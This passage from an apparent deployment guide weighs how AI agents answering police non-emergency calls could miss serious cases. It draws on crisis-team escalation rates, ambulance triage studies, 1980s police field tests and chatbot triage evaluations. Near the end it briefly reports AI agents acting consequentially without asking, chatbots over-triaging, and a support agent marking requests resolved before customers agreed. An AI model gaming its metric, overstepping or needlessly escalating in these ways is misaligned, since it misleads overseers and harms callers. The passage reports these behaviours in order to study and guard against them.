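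A low backup rate can also mean that the team failed to notice danger, or that the danger began after it left. Researchers can look for such cases by counting later calls from the same place. Davis and colleagues did this and found that a CAHOOTS response made another 911 call less likely in the following weeks, which suggests that the teams did not leave many problems unsolved. But the clearest result came from calls that CAHOOTS answered when it expanded into new hours and areas, and police also attended about 60% of those calls. An agent's own escalation rate has the same weakness to a greater degree, since an agent that never recognised danger would have a rate of zero.

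Denver's Support Team Assisted Response (STAR) reported a rate of zero. The team responded to 748 incidents in its first six months, from June 2020. Police at the scene had asked for its help in about a third of them. In the rest, the team arrived first and never needed police support, Scientific American reported. Dispatchers had excluded calls with evidence of weapons, threats or violence. Chance may also have contributed to the zero, since there were only about 500 such calls. When none of *n* independent cases goes wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, using the usual 95% confidence level. For STAR, that upper limit is about 0.6%.

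STAR was still operating in July 2025, with 30 to 40 staff (Georgetown Law, 2025). HEART, the team in Durham, North Carolina, was answering calls in September 2026. In Eugene, CAHOOTS closed on 7 April 2025 after the clinic that ran it ran short of money and staff (Caven, 2025, *Gap Analysis of Eugene's Crisis Response Services Post-CAHOOTS Closure*). CAHOOTS vans were still running in Springfield in September 2026 (KLCC, 2026, *UO researchers*), but by November that contract was winding down and the city was seeking new bids (Schrock-Clevenger, 2026, *Springfield opens new bid process for mobile crisis services*).

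A county team now handles acute mental health crises around Eugene. It took 3,124 calls between April and October 2025, and Caven, the city's fire chief, reports that Eugene police were present at about 4% of them. This measure differs from the CAHOOTS rate because officers may have arrived first or come along as a precaution. The 4% figure may also be too low, because the calls came from the whole county and it counts only Eugene police.

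Caven also proposed that the city consider paying for an extra clinical team if too many calls to a new outreach service needed escalation after hours. The memo gives the threshold only as "X%".

### A second assessment by telephone

Some ambulance services check low-priority calls again before deciding what to send. The first call-taker looks for signs of an emergency and, if they find none, transfers the caller to a nurse or paramedic, who asks more detailed questions. This clinician can advise the caller to look after themselves, arrange a visit from a doctor, or send the call back for an emergency ambulance. The share of calls sent back is another escalation rate, measured after trained staff have questioned each caller twice.

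Eastwood, Morgans and colleagues (2019) studied such a service in Melbourne, Australia, in *The appropriateness of low-acuity cases referred for emergency ambulance dispatch*. Between September 2009 and June 2012, its clinicians referred 29,579 callers back for an emergency ambulance, 27.6% of those they assessed. Of the 23,696 calls the researchers could match to ambulance records, the clinicians had asked for lights and sirens within 15 minutes in 1,882, or 7.9%. They allowed 30 minutes for another third and up to an hour for the rest.

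So in the clinicians' view, most of the callers sent back were not in immediate danger. If the unmatched calls were similar to the matched ones, about 2.2% of all the low-priority callers needed an ambulance with lights and sirens, by the clinicians' judgment. If every unmatched call had been that urgent, which is very unlikely, the share would have been about 7%.

Ambulance crews' records suggest that the clinicians had identified sicker patients. Crews gave oxygen to 33% of the most urgent group and 11% of the least urgent, and heart or circulation drugs to 11.5% and 0.6%. Overall treatment rates were much closer, at 59% and 54%, mainly because crews often gave the least urgent group painkillers. Eastwood and colleagues concluded that sending these callers an ambulance was generally appropriate, although nearly half of all those sent back received no treatment that required a paramedic.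 Three of the four researchers had held posts with the ambulance service or its telephone service.

Escalation rates at other services vary widely. Vecellio, Raban and Westbrook (2012), in *Secondary ambulance triage service models and outcomes*, collected these figures:

| Service | Period | Callers assessed again | Share sent back for an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County, Washington | Before 2000 | 133 | 17% |
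| Melbourne | 2011–12 | 48,090 | 25% |
| London and West Midlands | 1998–99 | 635 | 48% |
| Wales | 2010–11 | 39,382 | 54% |
| Three British services, in a trial | 2003–04 | 1,766 | 67% |

Part of the spread comes from what the services counted. In the trial with the 67% rate, only 44% of the calls sent back needed an emergency response, while the others were for falls, transport and similar reasons. About 29% of all callers in the trial therefore needed an emergency response, which is close to Melbourne's rate. The clinician and the software also affect the escalation rate. Nurses in one British study were about 28% more likely than paramedics to recommend something other than an ambulance. In another, four nurses who each used different software gave inconsistent advice on the same scenario.

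The second assessment also delays the ambulance for callers who do need one. In the American trial in King County, an average of about 12 minutes passed between the first call and the decision to send the caller back.

Eastwood and colleagues did not follow the callers who were refused an emergency ambulance, so their study cannot show how many came to harm. *Secondary triage in prehospital emergency ambulance services*, an earlier systematic review by Eastwood, Morgans and colleagues, covered six articles and one report from Britain and the United States. They found few adverse events, as they had expected because a call-taker had already ranked the patients as low priority, and concluded that the second assessment was safe. Vecellio and colleagues also found few reports of serious harm, but noted that investigators had blamed several preventable deaths on failings in telephone triage more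 generally.

Harm may be common even when few cases of it are reported. Spangler (2020) points out that incident reports have missed a substantial share of adverse events in hospitals, even though hospital staff, unlike telephone staff, can see the patients.

Following up every caller gives a more reliable figure. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, a study of suspected COVID-19, tracked 12,653 patients for 30 days after an emergency call. The service had sent no ambulance to 2,000 of them, and 70 of these died or needed organ support, a false omission rate of 3.5%. Given sampling error, the true rate was probably between 2.8% and 4.4%. The service missed only 5% of the patients with these outcomes, but it did this by sending an ambulance to 84% of callers. COVID-19 can worsen over several days, so some of the 70 may have been only mildly ill when they called. The follow-up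 included them, but a backup or send-back rate would have left them out.

### A first estimate for the deployer's own cases

A deployer can turn an escalation rate into a rough estimate of how many cases of a given type prove serious:

Share that proves serious = escalation rate × share of escalations that were serious ÷ share of serious cases that somebody escalated

The division corrects for serious cases that nobody noticed. If people escalated only half of the serious cases, the actual number was twice the number they escalated.

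Suppose a police service expects its agent to close 10,000 noise complaints a year and uses CAHOOTS welfare checks, which had a 4% escalation rate, as the nearest comparison. If only a response with lights and sirens counts as serious, about 8% of those escalations were serious, assuming that welfare checks resembled the other backup calls. If every request for backup counts, all of them were serious. Nobody knows how many serious cases the teams failed to escalate, so the police service might assume that they escalated between half and all of them. The estimated share of complaints that prove serious is then between 0.3% (8% of 4%, with none missed) and 8% (the full 4%, doubled because half were missed), or about 30 to 800 cases a year.

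The other figures fall within or near that range. Melbourne's 2.2% would mean 220 cases, and the ceiling from Chandler would allow up to 1,100 domestic disturbances. A working figure of 200 is reasonable, but the true number could be several times higher or lower. Noise complaints may be safer than welfare checks because most involve only noise. But they may also be more dangerous, because in Eugene a dispatcher screened each welfare check for signs of violence and a team then went to look.

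Small samples widen the range further. The 33% backup rate for trespass is based on 69 calls, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 45%. Even 23% would be a strong reason not to assign trespass complaints to an agent that cannot send anyone to the scene.

Adding this estimate to the false omission rate from intake could count some calls twice, because ambulance crews' findings include some patients who became worse while waiting, and backup requests include some calls that a dispatcher misread. If both estimates were accurate and covered the same calls, the true share of serious cases would be at least the larger of the two and at most their sum.

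A deployer can narrow the range with its own records. Before the agent takes any calls, the police service could randomly select 1,000 noise complaints that its staff closed last year and search for an assault report or an ambulance at the same address within 24 hours. If it found 12, its estimate would be 1.2%, with a likely range of 0.7% to 2.1%. That range is threefold, compared with 25-fold from the Eugene figures. Some of the 12 would be coincidences, such as an ambulance for an elderly neighbour, so someone would have to read each record. The search would also miss violence that led to neither a report nor an ambulance. If that were half of all the violence, the true share would be about 2.4%.

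## Choosing which cases the agent may take

Once a deployer has estimated how many noise complaints turn out to be serious, it must decide which ones the agent may take and write that decision down as an admission rule. American police departments wrote similar rules in the early 1980s, when calls were increasing and budgets were shrinking. Their approach, which they called differential police response, was to sort calls so that some got a delayed visit, a telephone report or another service instead of an immediate patrol car.

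The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, designed a field test of the approach in October 1980. Police in Garden Grove, California, Greensboro, North Carolina, and Toledo, Ohio, then carried it out. *Evaluation of the Differential Police Response Field Test* (McEwen, Connors and Cohen, 1986) describes the rules in enough detail for a deployer to borrow from them. The three evaluators helped plan the project and acknowledge that such involvement can turn evaluators into advocates.

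### How three police departments sorted their calls

Before the test, call-takers needed little more than a name, a location and a code for the type of crime, because an officer would go to the scene and find out the rest. The code for larceny did not show whether the theft had happened a minute or a week ago, or whether the thief was still there. To avoid sending a patrol car, call-takers had to learn these things by telephone. The departments therefore combined each type of call with descriptors, such as injuries, the chance of catching a suspect and the availability of witnesses.

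All three departments considered the time of the event the most important descriptor. They distinguished between events in progress, events that had just occurred and "cold" events, but they used different cutoffs. Toledo counted a property crime as recent for 5 minutes and a crime against a person for 15. Greensboro used 30 minutes for any event.

Garden Grove recorded the answers in a four-character code. In "1210", the first digit means a crime against a person, the second that it has just occurred, the third that someone is or may be injured, and the last that a patrol car should go immediately. Greensboro used 75 types of call and a five-digit code. Under its handbook, call-takers handling a burglary had to find out whether anyone could get hurt, whether the suspect was still nearby, when the burglary happened and whether there was evidence to collect. A burglary in progress got the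 first available car, while one that was already over and needed only a report could be handled by telephone.

Greensboro's call-takers could settle a call with a telephone report, a mailed form or a visit to the police station only if it met six conditions:

1. Nobody at the scene is injured.
2. Nobody is in imminent danger of injury.
3. The event is not in progress and does not threaten people or property.
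4. The event is not so recent that sending someone would help.
5. Nobody needs to collect important physical evidence.
6. The police have no suspect or witness to question.

These conditions did not cover calls that the call-taker ended by giving information or another agency's telephone number. For those, the department relied on the call-taker's understanding of the problem. About a third of all calls in Greensboro and Toledo, and 40% in Garden Grove, ended with information alone. Under Greensboro's rules, an AI agent could therefore give a caller the number of the city's noise office without first checking that no one was hurt. A deployer should apply the first three conditions to these calls too, because the police don't look into them any further.

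### What the field tests measured

For about four months before the test, call-takers chose a response under the new system but still sent a car as usual. The departments then divided eligible non-emergency calls between the new responses and the old ones. In Garden Grove, a computer alternated calls between the two. In Greensboro, two groups of call-takers worked alternating four-day blocks, and only one group used the new responses. In Toledo, one call-taker's desk served as the control and received 21% of the eligible calls.

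McEwen and colleagues call this "quasi-randomization" because the departments did not draw lots for each call. They could still compare similar calls from the same months. They left emergencies out of the experiment and did not delay any visits at random, since dispatchers would have had to hold back available cars.

The best-known result comes from Greensboro, where up to 46.4% of calls could do without an immediate patrol car. This is a share of the 17,479 calls that needed some police action on the days when the new responses were in use. McEwen and colleagues report that other staff handled 19.5% of these calls without a patrol car and another 26.9% were eligible for a delayed visit, so an officer would still go to more than half of the calls in the 46.4%. These figures exclude calls that ended with information alone.

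The closest figure for an agent that cannot send anyone is much lower, at 13%. That is the share of calls needing action that Greensboro's telephone unit handled (2,282 calls), and police officers staffed the unit. Evidence technicians, parking enforcement and other units took the rest of the 19.5% handled without a patrol car. Other staff had already handled 10.4% of calls without a patrol car under the old procedure, so the new rules added only about nine percentage points.

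Even experienced staff with detailed rules found it hard to settle noise complaints by telephone. On the same days, Greensboro sent patrol cars to 495 of 595 noise calls, or 83%. Not all of these calls were necessarily dangerous, since a loud party may need an officer to quieten it even if everyone is safe, and the department admitted that it had been conservative.

The departments had hoped that diverting calls would free cars to reach emergencies sooner. In Greensboro, average travel time to the most urgent calls was 4.5 minutes under the new system and 4.9 under the old one, which McEwen and colleagues did not consider a significant improvement. A deployer should check that the time an agent saves is used to help serious cases before citing that benefit as a reason to let the agent take more kinds of cases.

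Callers were nearly as satisfied with a delayed visit or a telephone report as with a patrol car sent immediately. Across the three cities, an average of 95.4% were satisfied with an immediate visit, 94.4% with a delayed one and 94.2% with a telephone report. The gap was wider in the share who were "very satisfied". In Greensboro, that share was 70% for an immediate visit and 60% for a telephone report.

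However, satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. Interviewers usually phoned callers two or three days after the incident, and the caller is often not the person in danger. The man in the block of flats might be satisfied with a polite agent even if it recorded an assault as noise.

The departments also checked for misclassified calls by having reviewers listen to a random sample of each call-taker's recordings and compare the handling with the written procedure. The reviewers found errors in 5% to 13% of calls, depending on the city. In Garden Grove, three-quarters of the errors came from asking too few questions and getting too little description of possible suspects. One or two call-takers in each city made most of the errors, so retraining a few people could improve the results.

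These error rates measure how often call-takers departed from the procedure, not how often someone came to harm. A call-taker could follow every rule and still send an assault victim to the telephone unit. The evaluation by McEwen and colleagues covered surveys, call volumes, training, costs and staff schedules, but it did not follow up diverted calls to look for later injuries or crimes. All three departments kept the new system, which suggests that it was workable but does not show how many serious cases it missed.

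### A list of permitted cases or a list of forbidden ones

A permitted list names the cases that the agent may take, and the rest go to a person. A forbidden list names the cases that must go to a person, and the agent may take the rest. The choice matters most for cases that nobody thought of when writing the list, because the agent may take them under a forbidden list but not under a permitted one.

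Suppose a caller complains that an alarm has been beeping in the next flat for two days. If the police service has barred the agent only from handling assaults, fires, threats and medical emergencies, the agent may treat the call as a noise complaint. If the service lets the agent handle only complaints about music, parties, barking dogs and building work, the call goes to a person, who may wonder why nobody in the flat has switched the alarm off.

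A list of permitted cases is the safer starting point because no deployer can foresee every dangerous case, though staff will have to handle the many harmless calls that fall outside it. A catch-all entry removes most of the protection. In Toledo, call-takers could deal with noisy parties, barking dogs, some parking violations and "other minor complaints" by telephoning the offender with a warning. An agent applying that last entry has to judge for itself whether a complaint is minor, and the list was meant to avoid relying on that judgement.

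The narrowest useful list of permitted cases contains only requests for information, which McEwen and colleagues suggested giving to a receptionist. A deployer should keep these requests separate from complaints that are answered with a telephone number. Both count as "information" in a workload report, but only the complaint involves a situation that could be dangerous.

A deployer that permits complaints also needs exclusions. Greensboro expanded the list for its telephone unit from 8 types of call to 25, including burglary, threats and assault. It could do this because a call on the list still had to meet the six conditions, which kept out the dangerous cases of each type.

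### Topics and facts

A rule based on topic alone would have sorted many of Garden Grove's calls badly. Among the calls that needed a patrol car, about 10% of crimes against people could wait up to an hour, compared with fewer than 3% of calls for assistance, which sound much milder. Burglaries also varied in urgency, and 29% of those that needed a car needed it immediately.

A single fact about a case can also mislead. In Garden Grove, 40 of the 192 crimes against people that were already cold involved an actual or possible injury, and a rule that let an agent take every cold call would have included them. Topics can also change, as call labels did in Chandler, Arizona.

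Facts differ in how easily the deployer can check them. The police service's own records show whether anyone else has called about the same address tonight, regardless of how perceptive or honest the caller is. What a caller has heard is less certain, but it is better evidence than what the caller has concluded. A caller who says "I can hear a woman crying" is reporting an observation, while one who says "They're moving furniture" is offering an explanation and may have chosen it because it is the least alarming one available. An agent should ask about the sounds and base its decision on those.

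### When the caller does not know

A rule also has to cover questions that the caller cannot answer. Greensboro's code had separate digits for "unknown" and "none" under injury, damage and loss, so a call-taker did not have to record an unanswered question as "none". Toledo had a code for callers who felt certain that something was threatening but could not say what crime it might be. One of its examples was strange noises with no known cause.

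In Garden Grove, language problems prevented officers from taking some reports by telephone, so the department sent a patrol car instead. In Greensboro, when the telephone unit could not reach a caller within an hour, it at first returned the call to the dispatchers, who sent a car. This happened with nearly 10% of the unit's calls, and the department decided that an hour was too short. After the test, officers kept trying for 24 hours and then closed the case as "unfounded".

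The change saved journeys, but the department no longer visited callers who did not pick up the phone. Instead, it recorded that there was nothing to investigate. Some of those callers had probably lost interest, but a person who is injured or afraid may also fail to answer, and the new procedure treated both the same way.

Suppose 10,000 people complain about noise in a year and 200 of the cases are serious. The agent asks each caller whether anyone might be getting hurt.

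| Answer | Serious cases | Minor cases | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| **Don't know** | 80 | 1,400 | 1,480 |
| **No** | 60 | 8,300 | 8,360 |

If the agent treats "don't know" as "no", it passes 160 calls to a person and misses 140 of the 200 serious cases. If it treats "don't know" as "yes", it passes on 1,640 calls and misses 60. Staff would have to take 1,480 more calls to find 80 more serious cases, or about 18 for each one. Most police services would accept that much extra work to find an assault. Neither rule catches the 60 serious cases in which the caller confidently answered "no".

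### Two designs now in use

New Orleans and the British police have recently made very different choices. The New Orleans system, which OPCD has used for about two years, handles emergency calls, but only in one narrow situation. The British system is for 101, the police non-emergency number, which receives 20 million calls a year. About four million of them are meant for other organisations, such as local councils, according to the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (August 2026).

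| Step | New Orleans 911 | British 101 |
|---|---|---|
| **Which calls the AI answers** | Calls from within 200 metres of a crash that the centre already knows about, and only when all operators are busy | Calls to the non-emergency number, before the caller joins the queue |
| **What the AI does first** | It gives the location of the crash and asks whether the caller is ringing about it | It matches the caller's reason to a set of likely reasons |
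| **What the caller must confirm** | "Yes", in any language | That the system has understood the reason correctly |
| **What the AI does next** | It says that the centre knows about the crash, and asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line | It asks safeguarding questions if the reason falls into a broad category |
| **What happens if there is doubt** | Any reply except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human operator | The call goes straight to the police |
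| **How a call ends without the police** | The caller hangs up, and the centre keeps the recording and call details | The system redirects the caller to another organisation |

In New Orleans, the centre's own system can check whether operators are busy and where the call came from, so the AI does not have to judge whether a call is serious. Responders already know about the crash, so a caller who hangs up after reporting it again usually loses nothing. Someone having a heart attack on the same street would hear one irrelevant question and return to the queue, which should cause only a short delay if they keep their place.

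This design also makes speech recognition errors less dangerous. Only a recognised "yes" keeps the caller with the AI, so if the software fails to recognise a reply because of the caller's accent, it is more likely to return the call to a person than to end it. A caller who stays silent also goes to a person.

The remaining risk comes from what the caller does not know. If a second crash happened at the same junction, a witness to it would truthfully answer "yes" when asked about an accident there. The AI also leaves callers to decide whether they have further information, but they cannot see what the centre has already recorded. A witness who has noticed a child under one of the cars may assume an earlier caller mentioned it.

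The British design could take far more work from staff because it covers many subjects. In pilots with 15 police forces, the system diverted calls about damage-only traffic incidents, fly-tipping (illegally dumped rubbish) and noise. *AI system to cut 101 waits by diverting millions of non-police calls* (Police Professional, 2026) lists Humberside, Durham, Nottinghamshire and Hertfordshire among those forces. The Home Office says that the system was rigorously tested to ensure that accents and phrasing did not affect its performance, and that callers can always speak to a handler.

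Asking callers to confirm the reason for their call protects well against mishearing, but not against a caller's mistaken idea of what is happening. The man in the block of flats would correctly confirm that he was calling about a noisy neighbour. Only the safeguarding questions could reveal the assault, so the protection depends on whether noise counts as a "broad category" and on what the system then asks. The Home Office's announcement does not specify either.

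Passing on doubtful calls helps only when the system flags them as doubtful, which depends partly on the threshold the deployer sets. The Home Office says that the safeguards ensure nobody who needs the police is "ever accidently diverted", but it gives no count of diverted callers who later turned out to need them. If the system diverted four million calls a year, even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean diverting 4,000 calls from people who needed the police.

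A deployer can combine the two designs. The New Orleans system uses conditions that ordinary software can check and returns every unexpected answer to a person. The British system lets callers correct misunderstandings and has a place for questions about danger. Noise complaints need all four features, because the topic is broad and nobody has yet gone to the scene.

### An admission rule for noise complaints

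The police service in the running example could begin with the following rule. The agent may close a noise complaint only if all five conditions are true:

1. The noise is music, a party, a barking dog or building work.
2. It comes from somewhere other than the caller's home, and the caller has given the address.
3. The caller has not heard screaming, crying, threats, angry shouting, blows or breaking objects, and has no other reason to think that someone is hurt or afraid.
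4. The caller is not in a dispute with the people making the noise and does not plan to confront them.
5. Police records show no other call about the address in the past 24 hours and no report of violence there in the past year.

The agent must pass the call to a person if any answer is missing, uncertain or contradictory. It must do the same if the caller is a child, seems confused or very distressed, or asks for a person. If the line drops before the agent has finished its questions, a staff member must call back.

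The first condition is a list of permitted cases with no catch-all entry, and the others exclude dangerous cases that the list would otherwise allow. The fifth is adapted from Toledo, where police sent a patrol car after a second complaint about the same noise. The 24-hour and one-year periods are starting values that the police service should adjust to its own records. Software can look up those records without relying on the model's judgement.

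The agent should first ask "What can you hear?" and let the caller answer freely. It can then ask about anything in the third condition that the caller has not mentioned. If the agent starts with a list of alarming sounds, a caller who has already decided that the problem is only noise may say "no" without thinking about each one.

The agent can still serve its purpose if callers are allowed to ask for a person. In the field tests, callers could insist on a patrol car, and only 1.2% of the cars Toledo sent were for such requests. The share in Garden Grove was 7.9%, but the department found that sympathetic call-takers often offered a car before the caller demanded one. People may be less willing to deal with a machine than to make a report to an officer by telephone, so the police service should expect more requests than Toledo had.

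The delegated scope also limits what the agent may do with a complaint it accepts. It may record the complaint, give the caller the noise office's number and tell them to call 911 if any of the sounds in the third condition begin. It may not promise that an officer will come. McEwen and colleagues describe a New York case in which a 911 call-taker told a woman reporting a possible assault that help would come "right away". The call-taker had written down the wrong address, and an intruder killed her. In 1983 the state's highest court upheld an award of $800,000 to her estate because the promise had created a duty to her in particular.

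We can first test the rule on the call from the man in the block of flats, who says his neighbours are "banging the furniture and shouting again". The call fails the first condition because banging furniture is not on the list, and it fails the third because of the shouting. The word "again" is another reason to check the records. The agent passes the call to a dispatcher, who can ask what the neighbours are shouting.

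The result is less certain if the same man is tired and reports "a party upstairs", which is on the permitted list. If he answers "What can you hear?" with "a woman yelling and things getting thrown about", the agent still passes him on. If he just says "noise", the agent has to ask about each sound, and an impatient caller may deny hearing any of them. The rule makes the danger easier to find, but the agent still depends on his answers.

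In the second test, a woman complains that music has been coming through her wall for two hours. The agent asks whether she has heard anyone shouting or crying, and she replies that she can't hear anything over the music. Under the rule as written, this is an uncertain answer and the call must go to a person. But most people who complain about very loud music could say the same, so the agent would transfer many of the calls that the police service most wanted it to take.

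The police service could amend the rule so that the agent asks the caller whether she heard anything worrying before the music started or between songs. If she says "no", the agent may accept the complaint, but it must record that she could not hear voices and mark the case for a second look. This recovers much of the saving. However, the agent will accept some calls in which somebody has turned up the music to hide an assault, and the police service should record that it chose to take this risk.

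In the third test, a woman quietly reports loud music, gives an address and answers "no" to every question about danger. The man standing beside her has been hitting her, and the noise complaint is her pretext for calling the police. Her false answers satisfy the third and fourth conditions. Asking her to confirm the reason for her call would not help, because she would have to say "yes".

The second condition can still apply to the call if the address is her own, but the agent should not rely on her to say so while the man is listening. The police service's software should compare the address with her phone's registered address or estimated location, and pass the call to a person if they match or if the comparison is inconclusive. In a block of flats, a mobile phone's location will often be too imprecise to distinguish one flat from another, so this check will also send some ordinary complaints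 to a person.

If a caller who might be overheard gives a neighbour's address and her phone appears to be somewhere else, the agent will accept the complaint. She needs a way to reach a person without explaining why. The agent could begin every call with "Press any key at any time to speak to a person", which would sound ordinary to anyone listening.

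## Testing before launch whether the agent recognises serious cases

Under the admission rule for noise complaints, a person handles any call that involves shouting or blows. The rule works only if the agent asks about the sounds, understands the answers and acts on them. The police service should find out how often the agent fails at any of these steps before callers depend on it. Some figures exist for current AI systems, but most come from written medical questions and very few from telephone calls.

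### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). They used a language model to help find 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. The agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking in 276 of these reports (4.2%), and had asked for permission or help it did not need in 81 (1.2%).

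These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't give an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many tasks required the agent to ask, and people rarely post about an agent that asked at the right moment. The 276 complaints could have come from a thousand such tasks or a million. The figures also don't show that agents act without asking three times as often as they ask needlessly, because people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question.

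Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 frequent users of agents, who read descriptions of failures and said which ones they had experienced. The ranking of failures by frequency in the survey was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on Reddit (correlation 0.03). Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure on their own.

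Users thought the types of failure they considered more severe were also harder to notice, and acting without asking was one of these types. These are opinions, some from people who had never experienced the failure. But they fit the police line, where a caller may hang up satisfied even though the agent treated their report of an assault as a noise complaint. The police service can't rely on callers to report such errors, so it has to test the agent on cases whose outcomes the service already knows.

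### Chatbots and medical emergencies

Most published miss rates are for chatbots answering written questions about vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a health tool that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same vignettes to test GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

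In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots from eight companies, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on psychiatric cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems.

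| Cases | System | Serious cases ranked too low | Cases ranked too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) | 83 of 128 non-urgent cases (65%) |
| The same vignettes | Six models, answering in prose | 48 of 96 judgements (50%) | 170 of 1,440 judgements on all cases (12%) |
| Psychiatry | 15 chatbots | 23 of 415 (5.5%) | 763 of about 1,260 non-emergencies (61%) |
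| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 8 of all 150 answers (5%) |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 10 of all 150 answers (7%) |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 11 of all 150 answers (7%) |

Much of the spread in miss rates comes from the choice of cases. The 64 emergency answers from ChatGPT Health concerned only four vignettes, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and the tool missed none in 128 answers. If they had counted all 192 answers together, the miss rate would have been 17% instead of 52%.

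ChatGPT Health did worst when the danger was in how the illness was likely to develop. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. The neighbour's call is similar, since an argument may be a warning of later violence.

The form of the answer also matters. The six models tested by Fraile Navarro and colleagues missed 17% of the emergencies in the original format, where they had to choose one of four letters, and 50% when they answered a patient's message in prose. But in every miss among the prose answers, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if a home test or a new symptom pointed to danger.

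A deployer can avoid this ambiguity by scoring what the agent does. On the police line, the agent either passes the call to a person or closes it. A sympathetic remark about the shouting should earn no credit if the agent then gives the caller the noise office's number.

The deployer also has to decide which errors count as misses. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash put 78% of the most critical emergency department patients one level too low on a five-level scale. The second-highest level is still urgent, so these errors would not be misses for a service that only needs to separate urgent patients from the rest.

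The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test missed few emergencies, partly because they treated most other cases as more urgent than they were. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate urgency more. When they missed an emergency, they often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly but chose a lower urgency level because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other standard sign of an emergency. They reported high confidence in all 23 answers that missed an emergency, so a rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have caught none of them.

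Weilnhammer and colleagues put every relevant fact into one message of about 560 words, which made the task easier than a telephone call. The man in the block of flats says only a sentence or two, so an agent could match these chatbots' results and still miss the assault because it failed to ask a question.

Small tests can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's non-emergency health line, missed one. A system that missed 45% of emergencies would still recognise all five about one time in twenty.

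OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have released newer models since these tests. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, published October 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. By August, Weilnhammer and colleagues could no longer get answers from Grok-3 or Grok-4 through the service they had used.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer version from each of four model families. The share of emergencies recognised rose by 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5 and fell by 4 for Gemini Pro. Each chatbot faced only 28 emergencies, so each rise or fall amounts to one or two cases. If a supplier replaces the model, the police service should repeat its own test rather than assume the results have improved.

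### Language models and emergency calls

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) is the closest published test to the neighbour's call. Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to choose a police priority for 15 invented 911 calls. Each call had two versions that differed only in how the caller described a person. In the six calls about violence in progress, every model chose the level that sends officers immediately in both versions.

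In the other nine calls, which were ambiguous, the description sometimes changed the priority. In one, the caller had overheard screaming and seen bruises on a neighbour the next day. The models gave this call a slightly higher priority on average if the neighbour was a woman. Guey and colleagues measured how much the answers changed but not whether they were right, so their study gives no miss rate. They also included the screaming in the transcript, whereas an agent on a noise line may first have to ask about it.

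A deployer should test the complete agent, including its instructions and rules, instead of relying on results for the model alone, because the surrounding software can change the results a great deal. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested telephone triage from short notes taken when a patient calls. Language models asked only to choose a level of care over-triaged up to 50% of cases in the main comparison. The researchers' own system, which makes a model choose a nursing guideline and work through its questions, over-triaged at most 2% and kept under-triage low. All five researchers are affiliated with the Polish company Vstorm, so an independent test would be valuable.

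There is little research on live emergency calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven dealt with recognising or classifying patients, and none of these relied mainly on a large language model. None of the 11 studies that developed a new model tested it on independent data, such as calls from another centre. Two randomised trials found no consistent improvement in dispatch.

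### What suppliers and agencies publish

Suppliers' published figures for AI call-takers mostly describe workload. Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls* reports a 71% deflection rate for the San Diego County Sheriff's Office. A deflection rate is normally the share of contacts that an automated system completes without involving a person. But the company does not define the term, and the 71% may include calls that the agent sends to dispatchers working from home. The company also gives both 250,000 and 350,000 as the yearly number of non-emergency calls.

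Figueroa (2026) reported in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* that, a week after the launch, the agent had diverted almost 20% of calls from 911 dispatchers. Callers who still needed a dispatcher waited 128 seconds on average one Tuesday, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. Figueroa named Hyper as the supplier, while Motorola Solutions describes the agent as its own product.

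Motorola Solutions attributes the deflection rate to repeated adjustments. The team looked for types of call that the agent was transferring unnecessarily, then gave it procedures for handling them. Each such change increases the range of calls the agent handles itself. The team would have to check that none of those callers was in danger to know that the transfers were unnecessary, and the company does not describe such a check.

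An agent can have a high deflection rate and still miss a large share of the serious cases. If the agent gave every caller who reported an assault the number of the noise office, its deflection rate would go up. A Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues described a customer support agent that was judged on how quickly it resolved requests and began marking them resolved before the customers had agreed.

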